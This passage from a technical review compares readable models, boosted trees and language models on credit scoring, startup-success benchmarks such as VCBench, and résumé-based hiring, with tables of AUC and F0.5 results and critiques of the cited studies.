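The lender could also use the better model to lend to more people. If it kept the default rate at 5.5%, it could approve about 83,950 applicants. Of the extra 3,950 borrowers, about 3,700 would repay, and the lender's profit would still be about $2.4 million higher than with logistic regression. Simulations on US data show a similar increase in approvals. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025), from the US research organisation FinRegLab, compared XGBoost with logistic regression on credit-bureau and bank-account data. XGBoost was up to 2% more accurate on the same data and raised approvals by as much as 4% at the risk limits that mainstream lenders would probably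 use.

A gap of 0.026 in AUC is therefore worth a substantial amount of money to a large lender, but it would get a loan for a few thousand more people at most. These figures also leave out any gain from correcting the data. If reading the scorecard helped the lender find a faulty column, as happened with New York's manholes, fixing that column could recover part of the loss.

### Language models on LendingClub loans

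*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared three small language models with a LightGBM model, using about 396,000 loans from 2007 to 2016 on LendingClub, a US online lending platform. 80% of the borrowers repaid. The researchers trained LightGBM on four-fifths of the loans, using 21 inputs. They then gave the language models the same inputs for each of the other 79,200 loans, and each model wrote a probability of repayment and a short explanation. The language models' training data and prompts included no outcomes from the dataset.

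| Model | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| LightGBM and Gemma-2-9B combined | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| LightGBM | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The language models did better than guessing, but their AUCs were 0.06 to 0.12 lower than LightGBM's. The average precision figures look closer because repayment counts as the positive outcome, so guessing already scores 0.80. Combining LightGBM with Gemma, the best language model, gave a worse result than LightGBM alone. Combining two predictors can help when they make different mistakes, but Gemma's predictions seem to have added little useful information about these loans to LightGBM's.

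AlMarri and colleagues found that three small language models given no training examples did worse than a LightGBM model trained on about 317,000 past loans. They describe LightGBM as a transparent and interpretable baseline, but they allowed it up to 10,000 trees with as many as 63 leaves each, which is too many for a person to follow. Their results therefore don't measure how much performance is lost by using a model that people can read.

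The inputs also made the task easier than it looks. They include the interest rate and the grade and sub-grade LendingClub gave each loan, from A1 for the safest to G5 for the riskiest, all of which reflect the lender's judgement of the borrower. A language model could do fairly well by knowing only that an A is better than a G. Ranking the loans by sub-grade alone would have been a useful comparison, because it is about the most readable model possible, but the paper doesn't report it. A lender assessing new applicants wouldn't have these columns unless it had already scored the applicants some other way.

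### What drove the scores

AlMarri and colleagues used SHAP to find out which inputs each model relied on. Twenty-one inputs have far too many possible orders for SHAP to average over them all, so the researchers sampled four for each applicant. To hide an input from the model, they filled it in from five typical loan profiles. Explaining one applicant's score took about

4 orders × (21 + 1) steps × 5 profiles = 440 model calls

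so explaining 250 applicants took about 110,000 calls for each language model. A more common version of SHAP would have needed about 2,205 calls per applicant. LightGBM can answer that many queries quickly, but every call to a language model means running the whole prompt again, and even then the result is an estimate. A short tree needs no extra calls.

The table shows the SHAP importance of some inputs, where a larger number means that the input had more effect on the predictions:

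| Input | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Debt-to-income | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.006 |

All the models relied on LendingClub's assessment. LightGBM used the 35 sub-grades and made little use of the seven broader grades, while the language models gave more weight to the broad grade and so made less use of the finer information. LightGBM had also learned from past outcomes that it matters whether a loan runs for three years or five, but Gemma and Qwen gave the loan's length almost no weight.

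The researchers separately asked each language model whether an input such as the debt-to-income ratio affects an application positively, negatively or not at all. All three said this ratio has a negative effect. Yet according to SHAP, high ratios raised Gemma's predicted chance of repayment, so its answer was sensible for lending in general but wrong about its own scores.

This is a single mismatch, and the evidence for it is imperfect. The question didn't refer to any particular score, four orders per applicant give only a rough estimate, and filling in hidden inputs can create loans that would never exist, such as one with an A grade and a 25% interest rate. But the mismatch shows why a lender can't accept a language model's explanation of its scores without checking it.

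Trained models can also behave oddly. In LightGBM, higher interest rates went with a higher predicted chance of repayment, the opposite of how the language models treated them. This may be because the sub-grade already accounts for most of the risk that the interest rate reflects. A lender using a scorecard would see the points awarded for a high interest rate and could question them, but finding the pattern in LightGBM required a SHAP analysis.

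Newer language models also have trouble working out what drives a score. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression and XGBoost on 39,239 LendingClub loans and asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank the inputs behind individual predictions. The models almost always reproduced the top inputs when the prompt included the correct ranking, but generally agreed poorly with that ranking when they had to infer it themselves. A few worked examples improved the rankings for logistic regression but not consistently for XGBoost. A language model can put a SHAP result into plain words, but someone still has to calculate the result first.

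### Language models trained on past loans

AlMarri's language models had no past loans to learn from, so the comparison partly measures the value of having that data. Beas and Díaz gave both kinds of model the same training cases. They turned each borrower's ten inputs into short sentences and fine-tuned language models on 1,000 past borrowers, half of whom had defaulted. They trained logistic regression and LightGBM on sets of the same size.

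| Model | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.817 | 0.452 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.802 | 0.407 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 0.801 | 0.408 |
| Logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.789 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4o, best result without fine-tuning | 0.753 | 0.289 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the language models' disadvantage. Without it, their AUCs ranged from 0.657 to 0.753, depending on the model and the prompt. The best of these results came from GPT-4o when it was given five examples and judged 20 borrowers at once. Prompts that asked the model to reason step by step, take its time and remember that the analysis mattered for the user's career did not consistently improve results. Adding the most similar past borrowers to such a prompt lowered Llama's AUC from 0.735 to 0.662. Similar cases had slightly helped Gemini classify startups, but those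 records included text descriptions.

The fine-tuned models came close to LightGBM and were about level with logistic regression, which gives a lender little reason to use them. Fine-tuning requires past loans with known outcomes, and a lender that has those can fit a logistic regression, which costs almost nothing to run and has ten weights that anyone can inspect. The ranking could change if every model learned from much more data, since a thousand cases is a tiny share of the 16.8 million credit operations the regulator's database covered at the end of 2020.

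The language models could also give written explanations for their predictions. A credit expert with over 25 years of experience gave 100 explanations from the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 an average rating of 5.5 out of 7, believing that a junior analyst had written them. Some were plainly wrong. One gave a payment more than 90 days late as the first reason for predicting default, although the record showed none. A model that predicts accurately overall can therefore still give an applicant a false reason.

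Evidence on newer models is patchy. In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 67% of FICO's home-equity borrowers correctly without any examples. GOSDT's seven-leaf tree classified about 72% correctly, although on different test cases. On another public credit dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 79% accurate and GPT-4.1-mini 55%, so accuracy depends heavily on the choice of language model. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) asked a GPT model to act as a LendingClub borrower and predict its own repayment. With this simple prompt, its predictions were weak compared with XGBoost's. These tests don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would score loans, especially if they had a lender's past cases to work from.

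### Product launches

Startup data can be in columns too. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) covers 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products and users vote for them. The task is to predict whether the company will raise a Series A, usually its first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. Only 528 launches, or 0.78%, were followed by one within that time.

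The researchers turned each launch into 61 columns, including votes, comments, daily rank and the number of people who made the product. They tried 144 combinations of method, inputs and settings, and settled on an average of three predictors built from boosted trees and logistic regressions. They then compared this ensemble with a plain logistic regression on 13,468 launches that neither had seen, 103 of which led to a Series A:

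| Measure | Ensemble | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| F0.5 | 0.097 | 0.045 |
| AUC | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| Successes among the top 50 | 5 | 1 |

The ensemble's lead in average precision is unlikely to be chance (95% interval 0.004 to 0.039). Its AUC lead of 0.027 is almost the same as LightGBM's lead over logistic regression in Chile, but average precision rose by about half here and by only 15% in Chile. When successes are this rare, precision depends on the few launches at the top of the ranking, so a small difference in AUC can come with a large difference in results. An investor who reads only 50 profiles would notice a weaker ranking much more than a lender who approves 80% of applicants.

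Even so, the figures may not show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Few people could follow a logistic regression with some 60 overlapping columns, several of them versions of the same rank, and the researchers didn't test a short tree, an optimised scorecard or an additive model. The trained models also used some future information, because the researchers collected the makers' follower counts in 2026, years after many of the launches. Removing those counts made little difference in a small check.

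Ihlamur and colleagues also tested three Gemini models, two of them from 2026. They used a separate set of 6,753 launches, 53 of which led to a Series A:

| Model | Average precision | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.127 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.034 | 0.129 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.022 | 0.067 |

None of the three Gemini models beat logistic regression on average precision. According to the paper, all three also fell below it on F0.5, but the paper's table puts Gemini 3 Flash slightly ahead, at 0.129 against 0.127. With only 53 successes, that difference is too small to be meaningful, and even the gaps in average precision are uncertain.

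The comparison also favored the trained models. They had 61 columns and the benefit of 144 experiments, while the Gemini models had a single prompt format and 11 facts about each launch, most of them rounded numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the three at reasoning, could use only 128 tokens to reason before answering, and the other two could use none. Better prompts and more reasoning tokens might have narrowed the gap.

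The researchers removed the product's name and description to guard against memorised outcomes. This made the test fairer, but it also took out the text, where a language model would be most likely to find information that logistic regression can't use.

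## Career histories: predicting which founders succeed

VCBench, a public benchmark, describes each founder's career both as a set of columns, such as the rank of her university and the size of her last employer, and as a paragraph of text. Researchers have used it to test readable models, language-model scoring and hybrids, so it is the closest thing to a shared test of the three approaches. But they didn't all test on the same founders or choose their cut-offs in the same way, and those differences explain some of the apparent gaps between methods.

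### The founders in VCBench

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) covers the careers of 9,000 founders, most of whom started US companies between 2010 and 2018. It uses the same $500 million definition of success as the Rule Forest test. A founder counts as unsuccessful if the company started with $100,000 to $4 million and, within eight years, was not sold, did not list on a stock market and raised no substantial further funding. A founder who sold a company for $100 million fits neither definition, so the task is easier than sorting all founders would be.

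Of the 9,000 founders, 810 (9%) succeeded. The real-world rate is about 1.9%, but a benchmark with so few successes would give very noisy results.

The records cover only what was known before the company started, and they hide who the founder is. In an early trial, OpenAI's o3 model, with web search, took under two minutes to name a biotech founder from two jobs at companies that the record described but didn't name. Chen and colleagues therefore removed names, places and dates, replaced each university with its world ranking, put job lengths into ranges and merged industries into 61 groups. They then asked two models to name 300 of the successful founders:

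| Model | Named before anonymisation | Named after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search | 77.0% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without search | 17.2% | 1.3% |

To see how much this protection matters, the researchers also had two models predict success from records that hid only the founder's name. F0.5 rose from 0.251 to 0.364 for GPT-4o and from 0.209 to 0.396 for o3. Those records also contain more useful information, such as the names of employers, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the scores rose mostly because the models recognized the founders.

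Half of the benchmark's 9,000 records are public, and the other half are private. Anyone can build a model on the public half, and the leaderboard ranks entries by their scores on the private half. This keeps the private outcomes out of the training data of future language models and stops entrants from adjusting a model until it fits the test.

### Nine language models

Chen and colleagues tested nine language models on all 9,000 founders, split into six parts of 1,500. The last column below is calculated from the other figures and is approximate.

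| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Founders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 0.251 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 0.221 | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 0.212 | 3% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 0.209 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 0.201 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 0.194 | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.162 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 0.151 | 49% |
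| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.118 | 0.5% |

GPT-4o's score works out as

F0.5 = 1.25 × 0.291 × 0.162 / (0.25 × 0.291 + 0.162) = 0.251

The same formula can be written in counts, which makes small samples easier to check:

F0.5 = 1.25 × successes flagged / (all flagged + 0.25 × all successes)

All nine models beat the F0.5 of 0.11 that flagging every founder would score, though DeepSeek-V3 only just did. The ranking partly reflects how readily each model flags founders. GPT-5 flagged fewer than one in a hundred and was right about more than half of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly half. Developers of trained models usually pick the cut-off that gives the best F0.5 on past founders, but these language models were not adjusted this way. If GPT-5 had given each founder a probability, and someone had chosen the cut-off on the public half, it might have ranked much higher.

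Scores also varied a lot between the six parts, although each part contains 135 successes. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.280 and o3's from 0.131 to 0.303.

Chen and colleagues say that several of the models outperform leading venture-capital firms. About 5.6% of the founders those firms fund at the start succeed, which is 2.9 times the real base rate of 1.9%. GPT-4o's precision is 3.2 times the base rate in VCBench. The two multiples aren't directly comparable, because precision doesn't rise in proportion to the base rate. If GPT-4o flagged successful and unsuccessful founders at the same rates as in VCBench, but only 1.9% of founders succeeded, its precision would be about 7.4%. That is still higher than 5.6%, but investors can only choose among founders who come to them and accept their money, and they had to decide before anyone knew which industries would do well.

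The newest of these models, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and the May 2026 revision of the paper adds no later ones, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do. Newer models aren't necessarily better at this kind of task. In the product-launch test by Ihlamur and colleagues, Gemini models from 2026 had lower average precision than a logistic regression.

### Boosted trees with one split each

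Yagiz Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, used only the columns and ignored the paragraphs. He built 28 inputs in four groups, which describe the founder's earlier exits (companies she had already sold or taken public), what she gave up to start the company, how well her education matched the company's field, and the shape of her career. He split the public half into 3,600 founders for training and 900 for validation, and ran more than 120 experiments with boosted trees, random forests, logistic regression and combinations of them.

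The best version was a boosted model of 227 trees, each with a single split. Boosted models are usually too large to read, but those built from one-split trees are an exception because each tree uses only one input. A reader can group all 227 trees by input and add up each group. For example, if one tree adds 0.4 to the score of a founder with at least one earlier exit, and another adds 0.3 if she has had at least two, the total is 0 for no exits, 0.4 for one and 0.7 for two or more.

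The result is an additive model with at most 28 step functions, each of a single input. If the trees had two splits, it would no longer be additive, because the effect of an exit could then depend on, say, the founder's university. Some interactions remain even with one split, because some of the inputs are products of others, such as exits multiplied by whether the founder has started several companies. The model is readable, but these interactions and the number of step functions make it harder to read than a scorecard with eight questions.

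The benchmark's organisers later tested it on the private half. It flagged 224 founders, of whom 73 succeeded, for a precision of about 33%, a recall of 18% and an F0.5 of 0.281. The F0.5 has a sampling margin of error of roughly ±0.05.

Deeper trees did no better. Ihlamur attributes this to the shortage of successful founders, which probably held back GPTree too. With only 405 successes in the public half of the data, deeper trees fitted the training founders but did worse on others. With these columns and this much data, he found no gain in accuracy from a model too complicated to read.

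### A model with one rule

Ihlamur also tested about the simplest model possible, which predicts success for any founder with an earlier exit and failure for everyone else. On the 900 validation founders, this rule had an F0.5 of 0.289, compared with 0.303 for the full 28-input model. An earlier 23-input version had only 0.220, so the simple rule seemed clearly better than that version.

The training founders tell a different story. Ihlamur reports that the rule flagged 106 of them with a precision of 24.5%, which means 26 successes. His validation figures imply 13 successes among 36 flagged. The count version of the formula gives:

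| Founders | Flagged | Succeeded | All successes | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 36 | 13 | 81 | 0.289 |
| Training | 106 | 26 | 324 | 0.174 |
| Whole public half | 142 | 39 | 405 | 0.200 |

The rule wasn't fitted to the training founders, so the difference between 0.174 and 0.289 comes from how the founders were split, not from overfitting. On average, a random split would put a fifth of the 39 successful founders with earlier exits, or about 8, in the validation group. This split put 13 there, and a random split would put 13 or more there only about 3% of the time.

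A score of about 0.20 is therefore a better estimate for the rule than 0.289, which makes the full model look better than it does in Ihlamur's own comparison. On the validation founders, the full model flagged only 18 more people than the rule and found 5 more successes. But it still scored 0.281 on the private half, where the rule probably would have dropped (Ihlamur doesn't report its private score). The other inputs seem to add about 0.08, although they appeared to add almost nothing on a split of 900 founders.

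Some of the paper's other figures on exits are inconsistent. Ihlamur writes that 84% of the dataset's successful founders had no earlier exit. That is true of the validation group (68 of 81), but the share in the whole public half was 90% (366 of 405). He also says that a tree that splits on exits leaves about 65 successes on one side, but only 39 successful founders had any exits. He reports that 60% of founders with two exits succeeded, which his other figures suggest was three out of five people. A separate study of the same public data supports the total of 39, so the mistakes are probably in the text and not in the data.

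### The information ceiling

Ihlamur then used a language model, Claude Haiku, to extract nine features from each founder's paragraph, such as depth of expertise and signs of conviction. With these features added for two-thirds of the founders, the average F0.5 in cross-validation (training on most of the founders and testing on the rest, in rotation) rose from 0.254 to 0.261, but with them added for all founders, it was 0.253. The trees predicted no better with the full set of new features, even though those features accounted for 26% of the total importance.

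This is because VCBench's paragraphs were generated from the columns. A paragraph may say that the founder worked at a large company where the column gives the range of employees, and it leaves out empty fields. A language model therefore can't extract any fact about the founder that the columns lack. The result shows that a second copy of the same data is useless, but not what a language model could find in a founder's own writing. Ihlamur makes the same point about biographies and pitch decks.

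He also argues that the dataset, not the models, limits F0.5 to about 0.25 in cross-validation and 0.30 on the validation founders. Most successful founders had no earlier exit, and they looked much like the founders who failed on every column he examined. He thinks a model would need information that VCBench leaves out to do better, such as the quality of the idea, the timing or the rest of the team.

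Ihlamur's experiments don't establish a ceiling on how well careers alone can predict success, though his argument that they can't predict much is plausible. All of his models learned from the same few hundred successes, so they may have agreed because there was too little data to learn more. A pattern that holds for one founder in 200 could be real but too rare to detect in a sample this size. A language model might still use that pattern, because it has knowledge from outside the sample. Ihlamur himself lists two leaderboard entries that scored well above his ceiling, at 0.340 and 0.366.

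### Rules written once as code

In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write rules but not to apply them. They showed GPT-5.2 the layout of the records and 120 founders, half of them successful, and asked for 30 rules as short pieces of Python. One rule checks whether a founder attended a top-50 university and has had an exit. The computer runs each rule on every founder, so the same founder always gets the same answer. This removes the main weakness of Griffin and colleagues' Rule Forest, where a language model answers each question and nobody has checked the answers.

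The method keeps a rule if the founders it picks out succeed significantly more often than average and make up between 1% and 50% of the total. A logistic regression then weights the surviving rules. In a second round, GPT-5.2 saw how the first rules had done and which kinds of founder they had failed to separate, and wrote 30 more. These were the results on the public half:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
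|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, first round | 30.6% | 21.0% | 0.277 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 30.0% | 16.3% | 0.257 |
| Rules, second round | 37.5% | 16.3% | 0.250 |

Mahesh and colleagues present the second round as their main result and say that it outperforms GPT-4o. Its precision is higher, but its F0.5, the benchmark's own measure, is slightly lower in their table. The table may be wrong, because a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 16.3% give an F0.5 of 0.298, not the reported 0.250. Averaging over several groups of founders can cause a mismatch, but usually a much smaller one. If 0.298 is right, the rules also beat GPT-4o on F0.5.

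Both figures are probably too high, though, because the researchers chose the rules using the outcomes of all 4,500 founders before dividing the founders for cross-validation, so the test founders' outcomes had already influenced the choice of rules. Some of the rules also rest on very few people. The strongest, based on cybersecurity experience, picks out 17 founders (0.38% of the total), of whom 10 succeeded. It and three of the other four rules listed as the best of the second round fall below the paper's own 1% minimum.

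As many as 40 rules passed the significance test over the two rounds. Each is easy to check, but applying 40 overlapping rules with different weights would be hard. An investor would do better with the 19 rules from the first round, which also had the higher reported F0.5.

A random forest trained on the public half did no better than these rules. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) compares four standard methods on 42 inputs, and the forest scored highest, with an F0.5 of 0.246. The paper calls this approach fully interpretable, but it relies on SHAP to explain, after training, a model too complex for a person to follow. It also says the forest is roughly 13 times better than the average venture fund. That figure seems to come from dividing the forest's precision of 25.1% on VCBench, where 9% of founders succeed, by the real-world success rate of 1.9%. The forest's precision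 is 2.8 times VCBench's own base rate.

### Written policies and trained reasoning

The two highest scores that Ihlamur lists belong to systems that use a language model to make the prediction. One of them, described in *Policy Induction* (Mu, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), follows a written policy. Mu and colleagues first had a language model read the profiles of 20 successful and 20 unsuccessful founders and write a list of guidelines. They then showed it more founders and their outcomes, asked it to revise the policy each time, and kept the versions that scored best. Experts could edit the policy at any point. To score a new founder, GPT-4o-mini reads the policy and the founder's profile and answers "True" or "False".

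The policy has fewer than 20 lines and anyone can read it, but the system as a whole is not interpretable. One line in an early version gives preference to advanced degrees from reputable institutions, without specifying how much a degree counts or how to treat a founder who has one but has never started a company. GPT-4o-mini fills in these details differently for each founder, in a way nobody can see, and there is no guarantee that it follows the policy.

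Mu and colleagues tested their best policy on eight sets of 1,100 founders from a different dataset. Its F0.5 was 0.446 on the first set and averaged 0.298 on the other seven, with a low of 0.191. The first score may be inflated, because that set was their standard test set and they used sets of that kind to compare policies and choose the best one. Policy induction scored 0.340 on VCBench's leaderboard.

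The top entry, which scored 0.366, is a language model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for each correct prediction. It writes out its reasoning for every decision, but as with other models rewarded only for their answers, that reasoning may not be what produced the prediction.

These are the main results side by side:

| System | F0.5 | Tested on | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trained on outcomes | 0.366 | Leaderboard | No |
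| Written policy, applied by a language model | 0.340 | Leaderboard | No |
| Rule Forest | 0.281 | Leaderboard | The rule, but not the answers |
| One-split trees | 0.281 | Private half | Yes, with effort |
| Rules as code, first round | 0.277 | Public half | Yes |
| One-split trees | 0.254 | Public half | Yes, with effort |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.251 | All founders | No |
| Rules as code, second round | 0.250 | Public half | Yes, with effort |
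| Random forest | 0.246 | Public half | No |
| Any earlier exit | 0.200 | Public half | Yes |

Scores from the public half should be compared separately from private scores, because researchers knew the public outcomes while building their models and the private founders may be easier or harder to predict. Ihlamur mixes public and private scores when he places his validation score of 0.303 between Rule Forest and policy induction. His private score only ties with Rule Forest's.

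### Is the gap at the top a cost of readability?

On the private half, the best readable model trails the top entry by 0.085 and the written policy by 0.059. If the leaderboard scores have margins of error similar to Ihlamur's, the 0.085 gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 0.059 gap may not be.

In the table, unreadable models did no better than readable ones trained on the same columns, so readability itself does not seem to lower scores. The random forest scored 0.246 on the public half and the one-split trees 0.254. The top entries' advantage comes from using a language model to make the prediction, not from complexity alone.

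General knowledge may be one advantage of language models. A language model may have learned that a director at a chip company has skills that a director at a retailer lacks, while a model trained on data with a few hundred successes can't learn what thousands of job titles mean. A readable model could recover some of this advantage if a language model or an expert wrote the right rules.

Language models also benefit from hindsight, because these companies started in the 2010s and the models learned from text written years later. VCBench leaves the industry in the record, so a model can favour industries that later boomed even if it doesn't recognise the founder. Models trained on founders from the same period have some hindsight too, but the text used to train language models covers that history in far more detail. An investor choosing founders today would not have this advantage.

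A model may also recognise some of the founders. Suppose a system like Ihlamur's also recognised 1.3% of the 405 private successes, the rate for DeepSeek-R1 without web search. If it then flagged those five founders and would otherwise have missed them, its F0.5 would rise from 0.281 to 0.295. To reach 0.366, it would have to recognise about 31 of them, or 8%. That is far above DeepSeek-R1's rate but below Gemini's 15% with web search, so recognition could account for part of the increase if a model recalled more founders than DeepSeek-R1. Nobody has published a recognition test for the top two entries.

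The results, even the readable ones, aren't wholly independent. Vela Research helped develop Rule Forest and build VCBench, and it produced both the top entry and policy induction. For the top entry, Ihlamur cites a code repository, not a paper. He also co-wrote the study on rules as code, much of which came from Vela.

The gap of 0.085 is best read as an upper estimate of how much requiring a readable model lowers the score on this benchmark. The true loss could be close to zero if hindsight and recognition explain most of the top system's lead. It could also be real, and an investor who cares only about returns would have reason to prefer the top system if its lead held for founders whose outcomes nobody yet knew.

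### What richer text would test

VCBench can't show what language models do best, because its paragraphs contain only information that is also in the columns. A pitch deck or a founder's own account of her plans would add information that the columns lack. In the Crunchbase study by Maarouf and colleagues, a language model did much better when it was given companies' self-descriptions as well as the columns, although some of the improvement may also have come from recognizing the companies.

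A good test would compare four systems on the same founders. A scorecard and a black box would use only the columns, while a language model and a hybrid would also use the full text. The language model's lead over the black box would show roughly how much the text improves prediction, and its lead over the hybrid would show how much predictive performance is lost by passing the text through a readable rule. VCBench can't separate these two effects.

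Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, come closest to such a test. They used the original pitch decks of companies backed by Sapphire Capital Partners, a British early-stage fund. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, read each deck along with search results and company records, and rated the company from 0 to 100 in six categories. Ordinary code then took a weighted average of the ratings, with the most weight on the founders. This method is a hybrid, but the model's answers are broad judgements rather than facts that a person could look up.

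The test used only the 142 of 243 investments that were at least three years old, because across the whole portfolio the year of investment alone predicted failures with an AUC of 0.72. None of the 73 investments from the last two years had failed yet. Among the 142 older investments, the year predicted failures no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC for failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ratings, with a second review that could only lower them | 0.71 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
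| Model's ratings | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Logistic regression on sector, stage and size of first investment | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.75 |

The language model had far more information from the decks than the regression had from its three facts, yet its lead is small and the intervals overlap almost entirely. With 43 failures, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. It could also have produced a false one, because the searches had no date limit, the company records could show that a firm had since dissolved, and the model's training data ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes. The model found outside support for 64% of the factual categories it rated for companies that more than doubled in value, compared with 38% for companies that failed. Tang and Carson point out that either early success or looking up companies after the fact would produce this pattern.

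Only testing predictions against later outcomes, as in the Kickstarter tournament, can rule this out. Under VCBench's definition of failure, an investor who recorded predictions today would have to wait eight years to score them all.

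## Hiring: ranking applicants by their résumés

An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, whereas an investor can look up what became of a founder she turned down. Lenders don't see outcomes for the applicants they reject either, but a lender that approves 80% of applicants is missing only a fifth of the outcomes, while an employer who hires one in a hundred is missing nearly all of them. This makes it hard to measure how accurate any method of ranking résumés is, and therefore to tell whether a readable method is less accurate.

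Personnel psychologists usually measure accuracy as the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. They can calculate it only for the people the employer hired. If the employer hired the highest scorers, their scores are fairly similar, so other factors explain most of the differences in their performance. The correlation is then lower than it would be among all applicants, a problem known as range restriction.

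Performance is also hard to measure, and most studies rely on a supervisor's rating. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker have a correlation of 0.65. Agreement was lower for managers (0.57) than for other workers (0.68). An older review, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, had put the overall figure at 0.52. This noise lowers the correlation that a study can observe:

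correlation with one supervisor's rating = correlation with true performance × √0.65

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.50 with true performance among all applicants. Its correlation with one supervisor's rating would be about 0.40. If the employer hires the top 30% by score, the correlation with that rating among the people hired falls to about 0.22 (assuming bell-curve distributions), less than half the original 0.50.

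Analysts can correct for range restriction, but they disagree about how. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call a widely used 2022 ranking of 25 selection methods flawed and misleading. They argue that its treatment of range restriction makes it unclear whether one method predicts better than another or only appears to because its studies had less restriction.

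Some developers avoid the problem by predicting recruiters' past choices instead of performance. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn that records of these choices mix up which candidates a recruiter saw, which the recruiter liked and which were qualified. A model can get better at predicting the choices without finding better workers.

### Fixed formulas and overall judgement

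The best evidence on how to combine information about applicants is older than language models. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, reviewed 17 studies that predicted the same outcome in two ways. One was a fixed formula applied to every candidate's test scores, interview ratings and other results. The other was an expert's overall judgement, based on the same information and sometimes more. The table gives the average correlations with the outcome:

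| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Students' grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The two formula columns differ because some studies fitted their weights by regression, and fitted weights predict less accurately for new people than for the people they were fitted to. The main estimate is for an employer who keeps refining the weights as more outcomes come in, and the strictest is for one who fits them only once. For job performance, the formula's correlation is 57% higher than the experts' on the main estimate and 43% higher on the strictest. For advancement, the formula leads only on the main estimate.

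In five of the nine job-performance samples, the formula used equal weights, like the improper models that Dawes studied, so the weights could not be overfit. The formula did better than the experts in all five, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.38, compared with 0.16 to 0.30 for the experts. An employer with no data on past outcomes can therefore use a formula. Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from published research or from the pooled opinion of several experts.

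They explain the experts' weaker results with the lens model, a standard way of analysing judgement. If an expert has no useful insight beyond the information in the formula, then

expert's accuracy = formula's accuracy × match × consistency

Match is how closely the expert's usual weights agree with the best ones, and consistency is how closely the expert follows those usual weights from one candidate to the next. With an invented match of 0.9 and consistency of 0.7, the formula's 0.44 would fall to 0.44 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.28, which is the experts' actual average. Earlier research found that experts' extra insights add little or nothing, and that a formula fitted to an expert's own past ratings usually predicts better than the expert does.

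The finding comes from only nine samples, most of them decades old. Missing outcomes may also have exaggerated the formula's lead. If employers hired partly on the experts' judgement, range restriction would lower the correlation for judgement more than for the formula. But this effect is probably too small to explain the gap. Suppose both had a correlation of 0.40 with performance among all applicants and 0.70 with each other, and the employer hired the top 30% by judgement. Among the people hired, the correlations would be about 0.26 for the formula and 0.22 for judgement, a difference of 0.04 rather than the observed 0.12 to 0.16. No later review seems to directly contradict the finding.

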